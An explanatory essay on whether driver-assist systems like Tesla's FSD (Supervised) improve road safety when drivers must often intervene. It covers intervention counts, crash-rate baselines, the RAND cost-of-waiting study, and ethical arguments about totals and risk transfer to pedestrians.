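# Is a driver-assist system that reduces crashes an improvement if drivers must often intervene?

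## What driver-assist systems do and what counts as an improvement

A driver-assist system steers a car and controls its speed continuously while a person in the driver's seat watches the road and takes over when the system makes a mistake. Most carmakers now sell one on at least some models. Ford has BlueCruise and General Motors has Super Cruise. The best known is Tesla's FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, which works on city streets as well as highways. Owners have driven more than 6.5 billion miles with it, according to Tesla's *Article 39*, the evidence file it assembled for European regulators.

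Makers argue that cars crash less with these systems on, and that this is what matters. Some critics doubt the crash figures. Others grant them but still object because the systems make mistakes that the driver has to catch.

### One trip, one intervention

A hypothetical driver travels twelve miles to work in a Tesla Model Y. The car's controls are those described in Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a page of the owner's manual.

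The driver enters a destination, holds a button on the touchscreen and taps the brake pedal to confirm. The car pulls out of its parking space. It stops at a red light. On a residential street, another car backs out of a driveway and stops halfway across the lane, and the system slows down and steers around it. On the highway, it changes lanes without her approval. She has not had to steer or use the pedals since the car pulled out, but a driver monitoring系统 camera in the cabin tracks whether she is paying attention, and warnings appear if she keeps looking away. If she ignored the warnings, the system would lock her out for the rest of the trip, and after five lockouts she would lose the feature for a week.

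Eight miles into the drive, a row of cones closes the right lane. The car holds its speed a moment longer than the driver likes. She brakes and steers left, which switches the driver-assist system off, and drives through the roadworks herself. After the last cone, she presses a button on the steering wheel and the system resumes. It parks the car at the office.

She intervened at the cones, meaning she took over from a system that was driving. This trip will not appear in any crash record. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* lists construction zones among the situations where drivers may need to step in, along with debris, narrow roads with oncoming cars, and unprotected turns across fast traffic. Tesla states that the list is incomplete and warns that the car can "suddenly swerve even when driving conditions appear normal and straightforward".

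The system controls the steering and speed, while the system and the driver share the work of noticing what is on the road and responding to it. The system reacts to many things, but the driver has to handle whatever it misses, without knowing in advance what that will be. She therefore has to supervise it, which means watching both the road and the system.

### What the SAE levels state

The usual terms for this division of labour come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation.

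| Level | What the system does while it is on | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing sustained, though it may warn or brake for a moment | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and the system, and intervenes |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | Need not watch, but must take over on request |
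| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions and handles its own failures | Rides as a passenger |
| 5 | Does the same wherever a typical human could drive | Rides as a passenger |

Driver-assist systems are Level 2. The driverless systems in this comparison, such as Waymo's robotaxis, are Level 4.

SAE International warns against the common practice of reading the levels in the table as a ranking of merit or sophistication. The manufacturer assigns a system's level based on which jobs it intends the system and the driver to do, rather than on a test of the car. A prototype intended for Level 4 is therefore still Level 4 while a test driver supervises it and sometimes intervenes.

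According to the consumer version of the chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a person using a Level 2 system is driving even when her feet are off the pedals and she isn't steering. Tesla takes the same view of its own product and describes the level as a "delineation of responsibility" unrelated to technological capability. Responsibility here means a job. SAE International notes that it assigns technical roles, not legal ones, and that a role is what the design expects of somebody, so a driver who has stopped watching is still the driver but is neglecting her role.

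In *Risks of hands-off driving and system-initiated lane changes*, a briefing for the European Transport Safety Council, Mütze (2024) points out that an advanced Level 2 system and a Level 3 system on the same highway would look nearly identical to an ordinary person. Both steer, change lanes and react to traffic. They differ in the role of the human, whom Mütze would rather call a supervisor than a driver.

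"Level 2" therefore doesn't indicate how well a system drives. A system that drifts out of its lane every few miles and one that goes a year without a mistake can both be Level 2, as long as the maker expects the driver to keep watching.

### Emergency braking is a different arrangement

It is tempting to think of emergency braking, which hits the brakes when a crash is imminent, as a small dose of the same thing. SAE International leaves it out of the classification of driving automation altogether, because it acts only for a moment and does not change what the driver has to do. (Mütze files it under Level 1, which does not match SAE's text.)

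Mueller's *Advanced driver assistance*, an overview for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, describes emergency braking as a backup for a human who fails to brake. A driver-assist system instead relies on the human as the backup, which matters most when something fails. If emergency braking misses a stopped truck, the driver is in roughly the same position as she would be in a car without it, and she has presumably been watching the road, since she was driving. If a driver-assist system misses the truck, the system is steering the car towards it, and avoiding a crash depends on whether a person who has had nothing to do for twenty minutes is looking up. Emergency braking can also make mistakes, such as braking for nothing with another car close behind, but the driver doesn't have to supervise it.

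The two also have different stated purposes. Mütze separates "safety" assistance, which acts briefly in a dangerous moment, from continuous "comfort" assistance. Tesla's *About Self-Driving* similarly describes its features as making driving "more convenient and less stressful". Comfort features may also improve safety, and Tesla argues at length that they do. Mueller thinks nobody yet knows whether partial automation improves safety, whereas emergency braking has a record of preventing rear-end crashes.

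The distinction between systems that back up the driver and systems that need the driver as a backup has recently become less clear. Electrek's *Tesla Full Self-Driving can now take over manual driving* reported that in September 2026 Tesla announced a version of FSD (Supervised) that can switch itself on during manual driving. It steers around an obstacle when a collision is imminent and braking may not be enough, and it may also step in when the driver is heavily distracted or has turned the system off by accident. Because the same software can now fill both roles, the distinction depends on who is supposed to be watching, whichever program is running. This also complicates the statistics, because "manual driving" in such a car can now include some use of FSD.

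### Counting interventions

An intervention is necessary if the car would otherwise have crashed or done something plainly dangerous, such as running a red light. Many interventions are not necessary in this sense. Perhaps the driver at the cones didn't need to brake because the car was already about to slow down.

Nordhoff (2024) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's systems for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* and asked why they turn the systems off. Some said the car had steered into adjacent traffic. Others said that a passenger was uneasy, the car had taken a wrong turn, they felt embarrassed in front of other road users, or they simply enjoy driving. Passenger discomfort came up 28 times in the transcripts, enjoyment of driving 17 times, and steering into traffic 11 times. A script produced these counts by searching for pairs of key words, and the interviewees came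 from online communities, mostly Tesla ones, so the counts show how varied the reasons are but are weak evidence of how often each one arises on the road.

A larger category, with 138 mentions, covers drivers who took over because they *expected* the system to fail. Some of these takeovers prevent a crash and others prevent nothing, and the driver usually never finds out which. Tesla's manual encourages drivers to override the system whenever they are "uncomfortable or uncertain", which is sensible advice but makes the number of takeovers a poor measure of machine error. The number can also understate errors, since a mistake that the driver fails to catch never leads to an intervention.

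Driver-assist systems also request handovers themselves. Gershon, Mehler and Reimer, in *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, lent fourteen people a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month each. Over 5,514 miles with the system on, it handed back control 265 times, or about once every 21 miles. Some handovers followed failures of sensing or planning, but others happened because the car entered a construction zone or the driver accelerated. In most of the handovers that the researchers analysed, the car kept controlling its speed and gave up only the steering. Even with an alert, which was absent at the cones, drivers with their hands off the wheel took 2.4 seconds to resume steering, in which time a car at 65 miles per hour covers about 230 feet.

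This is why "often" needs a unit, and the most useful one is miles per necessary intervention. If someone drives 12,000 miles a year, a system that needs intervention every 20 miles will need it 600 times a year, and the driver is unlikely to forget to watch. A system that needs intervention every 12,000 miles will need it once a year and will seem close to perfect to its owner. Yet it would be dreadful judged as a driver, because few people come so close to crashing every year that a passenger has to grab the wheel. The same rate can seem low to the person supervising and still be very high compared with the rate at which humans crash, and only a figure in miles lets readers see both. The figure should also specify the type of road, because a rate measured on empty highways is of little use to a city driver.

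### Better than what?

People who disagree about whether these systems are an improvement are frequently comparing them with different things.

One comparison is between crashes per mile with the system on, the combined crash rate, and crashes per mile when the same car is driven manually. The combined rate reflects both the system and the driver supervising it, so the system gets credit when the driver catches its errors. Tesla thinks this is right, and argues in its European file that judging FSD (Supervised) only on how it executes manoeuvres would mischaracterise the design, because driver monitoring, driver education and the driver's ability to take over all contribute to its safety.

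Even here the baseline needs care. Tesla compares FSD (Supervised) with manual driving in Teslas that have emergency braking and other active safety features, and also with manual driving in old Teslas that have none. On local streets its rate of major collisions was 40% lower than in the cars with those features and 71% lower than in the cars without them. Nothing about the system changed between those two numbers. (Tesla also concedes that it could not control for weather, traffic density or time of day, any of which might affect when people choose to switch the system on.)

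A buyer or a regulator may care more about the alternatives. If emergency braking alone prevents most of the crashes that a driver-assist system prevents, the extra automation needs some other justification. Driverless vehicles are another alternative, but nobody can buy one. Mueller notes that they operate only in ride-hailing, freight and delivery services, and a person can hail one in Phoenix but probably not in a small town. Mütze prefers the Level 3 highway system already on the European market, which he thinks could deliver any benefits expected from supervised systems without requiring a human to monitor it.

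The comparison may instead be between the system and a human as drivers. That requires the system's unsupervised crash rate, which is how often it would crash if nobody corrected it. Researchers cannot measure this by letting customers' cars drive unsupervised and counting the crashes, so they estimate it from drivers' interventions. These estimates are only as good as researchers' ability to distinguish necessary interventions from unnecessary ones.

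Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers can be. Each row covers 100 million miles on the same roads.

| Who or what is driving | Crashes |
|---|---|
| A person, emergency braking off | 100 |
| A person, emergency braking on | 80 |
| A driver-assist system with a supervising driver | 70 |
| A driverless system | 30 |
| The driver-assist system with nobody correcting it | 10,000 |

The supervised car crashes less often than a person driving with or without emergency braking, but far more often than the driverless system. Without supervision, the same car would crash once every 10,000 miles on average, a hundred times as often as an unaided human. Its total is low because supervisors prevent 99.3% of those crashes. If they prevented 99.1%, the supervised car would have 90 crashes per 100 million miles, which is still fewer than a person without emergency braking but more than a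 person with it.

Suppose, though, that supervisors continue to prevent 99.3% of the crashes the system would otherwise have, and the table's figures hold. Fewer people would crash in this car than if they drove it themselves, but they would have to prevent a crash every 10,000 miles to get that result. Is the system an improvement?

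## The argument that fewer crashes settle the question

One answer is yes, and it takes only a few steps to reach:

1. Deaths and injuries are what matter most on the road.
2. The driver-assist system and its supervising driver together cause fewer of them than the driving they replace.
3. How the reduction comes about has no moral weight of its own.
4. So the system is an improvement, and withholding it costs lives.

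By this argument, the supervised car is better on the invented figures above, with 70 crashes against 80 for a person with emergency braking. Its driver had to prevent another 9,930 crashes, but on this view that is just a fact about how the car works, like its need for brake pads. This section assumes for now that real systems reduce crashes, which has to be checked against crash and insurance records.

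The conclusion makes two claims, and one can be true while the other is false. A system can improve on what people do now even if nobody would lose much without it, because something as good or better might take its place.

### What Musk and Tesla have argued

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, made the argument in July 2016. A driver using Autopilot, Tesla's earlier driver-assist system, had died that May in a collision with a tractor-trailer, and some people wanted the company to disable the feature. Musk replied in a new master plan for Tesla that Autopilot, "when used correctly", was already much safer than a person driving without it, so it would be "morally reprehensible to delay release simply for fear of bad press" or legal liability.

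Nextgov wrote in *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016) that this argument seemed obviously right at first, since nobody would hold back airbags or antilock brakes, but it couldn't tell how Musk had reached his safety figure. He had compared the national average of one death per 89 million miles with Autopilot's mileage, which he expected would soon pass twice that distance, according to road.cc. With only one known Autopilot death, the comparison could show very little either way.

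The words "when used correctly" are a bigger problem. Nextgov warned that without open data they become a "get-out-of-jail-free card", because the company can blame any crash on incorrect use. They also don't fit the argument, because if deaths are what matter, the rate should include everyone who uses the system, even drivers who film themselves with no hands on the wheel.

Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), a reply to a Washington Post article about Autopilot crashes, shows the same tension. Tesla called it "morally indefensible" not to make its systems available to more people. It reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot in the last quarter of 2022, one per 1.40 million miles for Tesla drivers not using it, and one per 652,000 miles for American drivers in general. It also discussed a crash that killed a woman named Benavides. Tesla wrote that Autopilot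 had limited the car to 45 miles per hour, but that the driver was pressing the accelerator to keep it at 60 when he ran a stop sign, and that the screen had displayed a message that the car would not brake. The driver accepted that he was responsible.

All of that bears on who was at fault, but the death still counts in the total, and a defender who relies on totals should accept that. The consistent position is that some people will misuse the system and some of them will kill somebody, but the overall figures are still better with it.

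Tesla comes closer to that position in its European evidence file, where it writes that the safety of FSD (Supervised) is "not contingent on flawless performance". This fits its view that regulators should judge car and driver together. Tesla is also more cautious about its evidence in the file than it was in 2024, when it called its data "incontrovertible". It now describes its comparisons as observational associations and says that readers should not treat them as causal estimates from a randomised experiment.

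That admission matters for a popular version of the argument based on drug trials. In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a trial that doctors stop early because the treatment is working so well that giving anyone a placebo would be unethical. Schneier contrasts this with the view of someone who co-wrote a forthcoming book and thinks regulators would have halted any drug trial with as many deaths. The neurosurgeon's argument is stronger in principle, since what counts in a trial is whether more people die with the treatment than without it. But a trial normally assigns people to the two groups at random, while Tesla's customers choose when to switch the system on.

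### What waiting might cost

*The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND, is the best-known attempt to count the lives lost by waiting. It compares two policies for highly automated vehicles, which drive themselves. One allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other delays sales until they are 75% or 90% safer.

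*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes the simple model behind the comparison. The user enters how fast total driving grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread, whether they lead people to travel more, how safe they are at first and later on, and whether cars already on the road can be upgraded. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs, but uses them to calculate deaths per year with and without automated cars.

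RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives a worked example:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of US miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
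| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to 520,000 more deaths in this pair of futures. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and waiting never resulted in fewer deaths in the long term. At best, the two policies had about the same number of deaths, but only if the cars improved quickly without being widely used, which the researchers found implausible. In the short term, early introduction resulted in fewer deaths in most scenarios but not all, presumably because people may drive more when travel is easier.

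Some rough arithmetic shows where the lives come from. If total driving and human skill stay the same, the deaths avoided in a year are roughly

annual deaths × share of miles driven by automated cars × how much safer those cars are.

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Automated cars that drove 10% of the miles and were 10% safer than people would save 370 lives a year, while cars that drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer would save about 26,600. So hardly any of the 1.1 million lives are saved directly by the cars being slightly safer than humans in 2020. The study's argument depends instead on the head start, which lets the cars spread and improve sooner.

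The argument also assumes that people know how safe the cars are when they go on sale. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) think this will rarely be true. A developer may expect a car to be 10% safer than a human driver, but with error bars wide enough that the car could be less safe. They also warn developers against accepting a low safety standard at launch because they expect updates to fix the bugs.

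Kalra herself stopped short of recommending release at 10%. A crash by even a fairly safe car could provoke a backlash that halts the whole industry, she told RAND, and the right threshold is probably "somewhere in between" barely better and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that it had no influence on the work.)

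### What changes when a driver must supervise

Kalra and Groves weren't studying driver-assist systems, though people often cite their RAND result in support of them. Groves made the familiar argument for automation, that automated cars are never drunk, distracted or tired. But a driver supervising a driver-assist system can be all three, and is also relied on to take over when the software fails.

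An analyst could still apply the model to a supervised car by entering the combined crash rate of the driver and software as the car's safety. Choosing the later values would be harder. It is reasonable to assume that a driverless car will crash less as its software improves, but a supervised car's crash rate also depends on how closely people watch the software, and Kalra and Groves do not list this among the model's inputs.

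The part about learning applies rather well to driver-assist systems, perhaps better than to driverless cars. RAND complained in 2017 that developers had only small fleets with trained safety drivers, so they accumulated miles slowly. Customers drove nearly 2 billion miles with FSD (Supervised) in 2025 alone, according to Tesla. If experience on varied roads improves the software, selling a supervised system is a quick way to get that experience. A defender can therefore argue that the system prevents crashes now and also speeds the arrival of a car that needs no supervision. The second benefit is a forecast, though, and a defender who relies on it is no longer arguing from the crash record.

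### Two moral theories that support the argument

Consequentialism, the view that outcomes make acts right or wrong, supports the argument most directly. In its utilitarian form, the right act is the one with the greatest expected total well-being. A death caused by faulty software reduces that total as much as a death caused by a sleepy driver. If a system prevents ten deaths from sleepiness and causes five from software errors, five fewer people die, so on this view the system is an improvement unless it does some other harm.

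*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) includes the objection that this reasoning takes a "purely utilitarian" view of what to maximise. Many people reject utilitarianism, but a defender can also draw support from a theory that does not add up harms and benefits across people.

According to contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, an act is right if it is justifiable to every person it affects, with each person's complaint considered separately. In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) gives the example of choosing between saving Ann from a fatal illness and sparing any number of other people a mild headache. A utilitarian would spare the headaches if there were enough of them, but a contractualist would always save Ann because no single headache sufferer has a complaint as strong as hers.

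This seems to count against an argument about totals, because one cannot justify a death to the person's family by saying that fewer people died overall. But Johann Frick argues in "Contractualism and Social Risk" that we should assess complaints in advance, when nobody knows who will be unlucky. Rüger describes Frick's main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves every child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand will die.

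Suppose a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Then for any one child the safe vaccine is worth 8 and the risky one is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Somebody who cared only about Ann would choose the risky vaccine for her, and the same is true for every other child. The choice therefore doesn't trade one child against another, and each family can be told afterwards that it was in their own child's best interest when it was made.

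The same argument can be made about driving. At the rates in the invented table, a person who drives 12,000 miles a year has about a 0.96% chance of a crash each year with emergency braking alone, and about a 0.84% chance with the supervised system. If everyone's risk falls like this, everyone has a reason to want the system, including the person it will eventually kill. But that is a large assumption, because a lower average doesn't guarantee a lower risk for each cyclist or each careful driver.

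Rüger rejects Frick's approach using a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes. The villain will either shoot at the one box with ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or shoot at the 25 boxes with heavy glass, leaving those hostages alive but disfigured, at 9.5 on the 10-point scale. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, a contractualist must spare her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in that box. Each hostage's expected score is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the other 25, so Frick's view favours the killing. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make the killing right.

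It's a good objection to the theory, but a defender of driver-assist systems can mostly avoid it. In the villain's game, one person dies so that others avoid a much smaller harm, whereas on the road people die whichever way society chooses, so the strongest complaint on each side is that of somebody who lost her life. Rüger's case would apply to a system that made millions of commutes more pleasant but left deaths unchanged or raised them slightly. The defender would then be weighing a death against other people's comfort, and the crash total would no longer support her argument.

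### Positive risk balance

Regulators and engineers call their version of the argument positive risk balance. A system meets this standard if it causes less harm overall than the human driving it replaces. Koopman and Wagner trace the idea to *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a report by the German commission of that name. Germany's transport minister appointed the commission's members, who included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired it.

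The commission wrote that licensing an automated system "is not justifiable unless" it promises less harm than human driving. That makes a positive balance necessary but not sufficient, although people often use the phrase as if a positive balance were enough. Other rules in the list support the argument more. Under one, unavoidable residual risks are no reason to keep automated driving off the road if the balance is fundamentally positive. Under another, introducing such systems may be ethically mandatory if it can reduce harm.

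The rest of the list asks for more than a good total. Technology should prevent accidents wherever this is practically possible, using every available technical option, including limiting a system to traffic that it can handle. It should be clear at every moment whether the person or the machine is in control, and abrupt emergency handovers should almost never be necessary. Manufacturers must do everything that one can reasonably expect to make their systems safe. The commission also states that no ethical rule always places safety before freedom, so it wouldn't accept that deaths and injuries override everything else. (A defender can live with that. Nobody is forcing drivers to switch the system on.)

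Like the RAND study, the standard was meant for other kinds of cars. The commission's discussion focused on Levels 4 and 5. When it discussed Level 2, it described systems that warn tired drivers of their own mistakes, which is nearly the opposite of a system whose mistakes the driver must watch for.

Even for driverless cars, the standard can be defined in several ways. Koopman and Wagner note that people usually express it in deaths per mile, but that it should also count injuries, use human crash figures from comparable roads, and consider whether pedestrians and cyclists bear more of the risk. One could also compare the car only with sober, alert drivers, and a system that is safer than the average driver might easily fail that test.

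### Is it enough to beat manual driving?

Even if a supervised system has fewer crashes than manual driving, another option may have fewer still. In the invented table, the driverless car has 30 crashes and the supervised car has 70. If the same money could have bought the driverless car, it would be odd to credit the maker of the supervised car with saving lives.

Some ethicists have used this reasoning to argue against human driving. *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) starts from the principle that, other things being equal, we should reduce the risk of death and injury when we can still keep most of the benefits of car travel. It concludes that ordinary driving may become impermissible once safer autonomous vehicles are on sale at a comparable price. In *When human beings are like drunk robots*, Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue that selling driverless cars is unethical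 if they are less safe than human drivers, and that driving is unethical once driverless cars reduce the risk to third parties. If these arguments hold for manual driving, they also hold for supervised driving whenever the supervised car is more dangerous than the driverless one. The same principle could therefore support using a supervised car today and rule out using the same car in ten years, if a safer driverless car is available by then.

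The defender can reply that people can't buy a driverless car. A car they can't buy saves nobody, and, as Kalra and Groves argued, people die in each year spent waiting for it. This reply seems right but incomplete.

But some alternatives are available now. One is emergency braking. In the invented table, the supervised car has 30 fewer crashes than an unaided human, but emergency braking prevents 20 of those crashes and the driver-assist system prevents only the other 10. Another alternative is a stricter version of the same product, which a maker could release as a software update. It might work only on roads where it makes few mistakes, or let drivers look away less.

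A defender can reply that a stricter system may prevent fewer crashes because irritated drivers turn it off. Tesla complains in its European file that the existing rules for driver-assist systems limit "usability and comfort" so much that people don't adopt a system that would make them safer. Suppose that manual driving with emergency braking produces 80 crashes per 100 million miles, a permissive system 70, and a strict one 60. If drivers use the permissive system for all their miles, the total is 70. If they use the strict one for 30% of their miles and drive manually for the rest, the total is 74. The strict system results in fewer crashes only if people use it for more than half their driving. So the system that is safest per mile may not be the best one to sell, and finding out which is better requires data on how drivers respond to frequent alerts.

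The permissive system is still an improvement on manual driving, because 70 is less than 80. But the alternatives cast doubt on the stronger claim that withholding the system leads to more deaths, since that depends on what people would drive instead.

### A gain now and a loss later

A system might also reduce crashes today and lead to more of them later. In the invented table, drivers fail to prevent 0.7% of the software's 10,000 potential crashes, which leaves 70. If the next version is ten times better, it would crash 1,000 times on its own. If drivers relax and miss 7% of those, the total is still 70. If they miss 10%, the total is 100, and the improved car does worse than a person driving with emergency braking and no better than a person driving without it.

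A consequentialist can't use current figures to dismiss this concern, because future deaths count too. The same is true of anyone who relies on the RAND study, in which later changes in safety mattered far more than initial safety. If early sales of a supervised system lead millions of drivers to stop watching the road, the calculation should include that effect along with the system's faster learning.

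The defender can answer that this is a reason to check each version, not to withhold the present one. If a new release raises the combined crash rate, the company can withdraw it, which no one can do with the habits of ordinary drivers. Driver monitoring can become stricter as the software improves. And if the software keeps getting better, it will eventually crash less without supervision than a human driver does, and inattention will matter less. On the figures above, unsupervised crashes would have to fall from 10,000 to under 100, so drivers could have to keep supervising the system for a long time.

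The value of checking each version depends on how quickly a company would notice a problem. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* states that an automated car must travel 482 million kilometres, or about 300 million miles, without a fatal crash to count as safer than a human with 99% confidence. At Tesla's 2025 pace, its customers drive that far in about eight weeks, while a small manufacturer's customers would take far longer. But that distance assumes no deaths. Telling a rate of 70 from a rate of 80 for the most serious crashes takes much longer, possibly longer than a version of the software stays in use, and people are driving with that version in the meantime.

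Koopman and Wagner think developers of self-driving cars should therefore track near misses and fix their causes before crashes accumulate. In a supervised car, the near miss to track is a necessary intervention that the driver made late. If a larger share of the software's mistakes lead to late interventions, even as the software makes fewer mistakes, drivers are paying less attention, and the crash total may not show it yet.

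## Whether it matters who is hurt and which crashes remain

A driver-assist system that reduces total deaths may also change who dies and how. Some critics think this change can make a system unacceptable even though fewer people die.

Suppose that 100 people in a country would die on the roads in a year of manual driving. With the driver-assist system, 60 would die that year, including 15 who would have survived if people had been driving manually.

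| | In cars | On foot or on bicycles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die under manual driving | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Live because of the system | 50 | 5 | 55 |
| Die either way | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Die because of the system | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Die with the system in use | 36 | 24 | 60 |

Real crash records could supply the top and bottom rows at best. Nobody can fill in the middle three, because that would require observing the same year both with and without the system. A drop from 100 deaths to 60 could mean that the system saved 40 people and caused no new deaths, or that it saved all 100 and caused the deaths of 60 others.

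A safety measure can be worth keeping even if it creates some new victims. Airbags have killed people who would have survived the same crash without one, but few people want airbags removed. The objections below depend on who the new victims are and what kind of crash kills them.

### Risk that moves onto other people

In the example, total deaths fall by 40% while pedestrian and cyclist deaths rise by 20%. None of those people chose the system, and some never ride in a car that has it.

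This is risk transfer, one of several problems that the engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen raise against judging automated vehicles by total harm alone. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), they agree that a positive risk balance is necessary, but they think a system should also not increase the harm to any distinguishable group, especially a vulnerable one such as children, cyclists or road workers. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who wrote that a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians may not be acceptable. They also report that an expert group advising the European Commission recommended, in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), that no category of road user should face more harm than before, and that vehicles should adapt their behaviour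 to reduce existing inequalities.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, imagine a more extreme case in which road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. The United States has about 40,000 road deaths a year, including 7,522 pedestrian deaths in 2022. On those figures, total deaths would fall to about 20,000, but pedestrian deaths would rise to about 15,000. Deaths among everyone else would fall from about 32,500 to 5,000.

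Risk can shift like this without anyone intending it. A car divides risk between people even when nothing is going wrong. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, call this a "statistical trolley", a term they credit to Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. The original trolley problem asks whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit somebody, and Robohub's *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley* complains that such dilemmas are overhyped compared with other problems of automation.

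A car passing between a truck and a cyclist will almost certainly hit neither. But suppose that moving half a metre towards the cyclist cuts the chance of hitting the truck from four in a million to one in a million, and raises the chance of hitting the cyclist from one in a million to two. Over a million such passes, the new position would lead to about two fewer collisions in total, with three fewer involving trucks but one more involving a cyclist.

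An engineer can make this choice explicit. In Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, a simple formula gives each possible path X a score:

f(X) = Σ s(x) P(x | X)

Here x is something that might happen on that path, P(x | X) is its probability, and s(x) is how bad it would be. The car takes the path with the lowest score. Most of the moral difficulty is in setting s, because somebody has to decide months or years beforehand how a cyclist's broken leg compares with a passenger's whiplash. Software without such a formula still divides risk among road users, because it has to position the car somewhere in the lane. A supervising driver could correct it, but she is much more likely to notice a car that swerves than one that always passes cyclists slightly too closely.

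The bull bar in the title of Bonnefon and his co-authors' paper is a simpler case. It is a metal frame on the front of a car that protects the car but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. A driver who fits one lowers his own risk by raising someone else's. If a driver-assist system shifted risk to pedestrians in the same way, having fewer crashes overall would not be a good justification to the pedestrians it endangered.

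Reducing total risk need not mean shifting it from one group to another. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared three ways of planning a car's path in simulation. One minimised the car's own risk, one ignored risk, and one tried to share risk fairly among the car, other traffic and vulnerable road users. Judged by the 100 highest risks in each group, planning that explicitly considered risk lowered it for all three groups. This result depends on the paper's model of risk, and the simulations produced few collisions to check the model against. Still, it suggests that better design could avoid some transfers of risk without raising the total.

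It also isn't obvious that buyers would insist on protecting themselves first. Krügel and Uhl asked 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users, and told them that any collision would kill everyone involved. The middle of the lane gave the lowest chance of a collision, but on average people moved the car away from the vehicle with more passengers, even when they imagined themselves riding in the self-driving car. They were accepting a little more risk to spare a larger group. A lone cyclist got only slightly more room than a lone motorist. So the participants cared who might die, but mostly they cared how many, which helps the defender of totals at least as much as the critic. (Imaginary risks are also cheap to accept.)

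A check for risk transfer should be based on a group's own risk rather than its share of the deaths. If pedestrian and cyclist deaths in the example had fallen from 20 to 18, their share of the total would have risen, but pedestrians and cyclists would not have been less safe. CNRS News, published by France's national research centre, makes a similar point about car buyers, who may worry about how they would fare against others in a crash and forget that the crash has become less likely.

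### Whether the people at risk also benefit

Road traffic would be impossible if nobody could ever impose a risk on anybody else, but a crash total isn't enough to determine when doing so is fair. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, separates several technical meanings of "risk", including the probability of an unwanted event and its statistical expectation value, which here is the expected number of deaths. An expectation value of 60 deaths doesn't show who bears the risk.

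Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, has proposed a test that does take this into account. Everyone starts with a moral right not to have others expose them to risk. That right can give way only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed, not just people in general.

Suppose the invented country has a million people. If each of them rides in cars and walks about as much as everyone else, each person's risk of dying on the road falls from 100 to 60 in a million, and the system passes the test.

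Now suppose that 100,000 of them never ride in cars, and that they account for half of the pedestrian and cyclist deaths.

| | Risk under manual driving | Risk with the system |
|---|---|---|
| 900,000 people who ride in cars | 100 in a million | 53 in a million |
| 100,000 people who never do | 100 in a million | 120 in a million |

The total is still 60, but the system now fails for one person in ten, and those people bear more risk so that the risk to others can fall.

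People who never ride in cars still benefit from road traffic, because trucks bring their food and ambulances take them to hospital. A defender could argue that these benefits count, since Hansson's test is about a whole system of risk-taking. But these people had the benefits before anyone switched on the driver-assist system, and if past benefits could justify any new risk, the test would permit almost anything. It seems fairer to ask whether the change itself, together with whatever comes with it, leaves them better off. A car that passed cyclists at a greater distance could meet that standard. So could a city that actually used some of the savings from fewer crashes to build safer crossings.

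The car's owner chose the system and benefits from it. Her passengers may not have chosen it, but they benefit too, so under Hansson's test they don't have the same complaint as the cyclist. Transferring risk is troubling partly because the people put at risk didn't consent to it, but whether they benefit seems to matter more.

### Crashes that an attentive driver would have avoided

The second objection would apply even if the system made every group safer. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert grants that Tesla's claim to be safer than human drivers is probably true in most cases. But in *Tesla Autopilot's negligence and regulation*, published on Interconnects, he asks whether people would accept a system with a tenth as many deaths overall but twice as many "completely preventable" ones.

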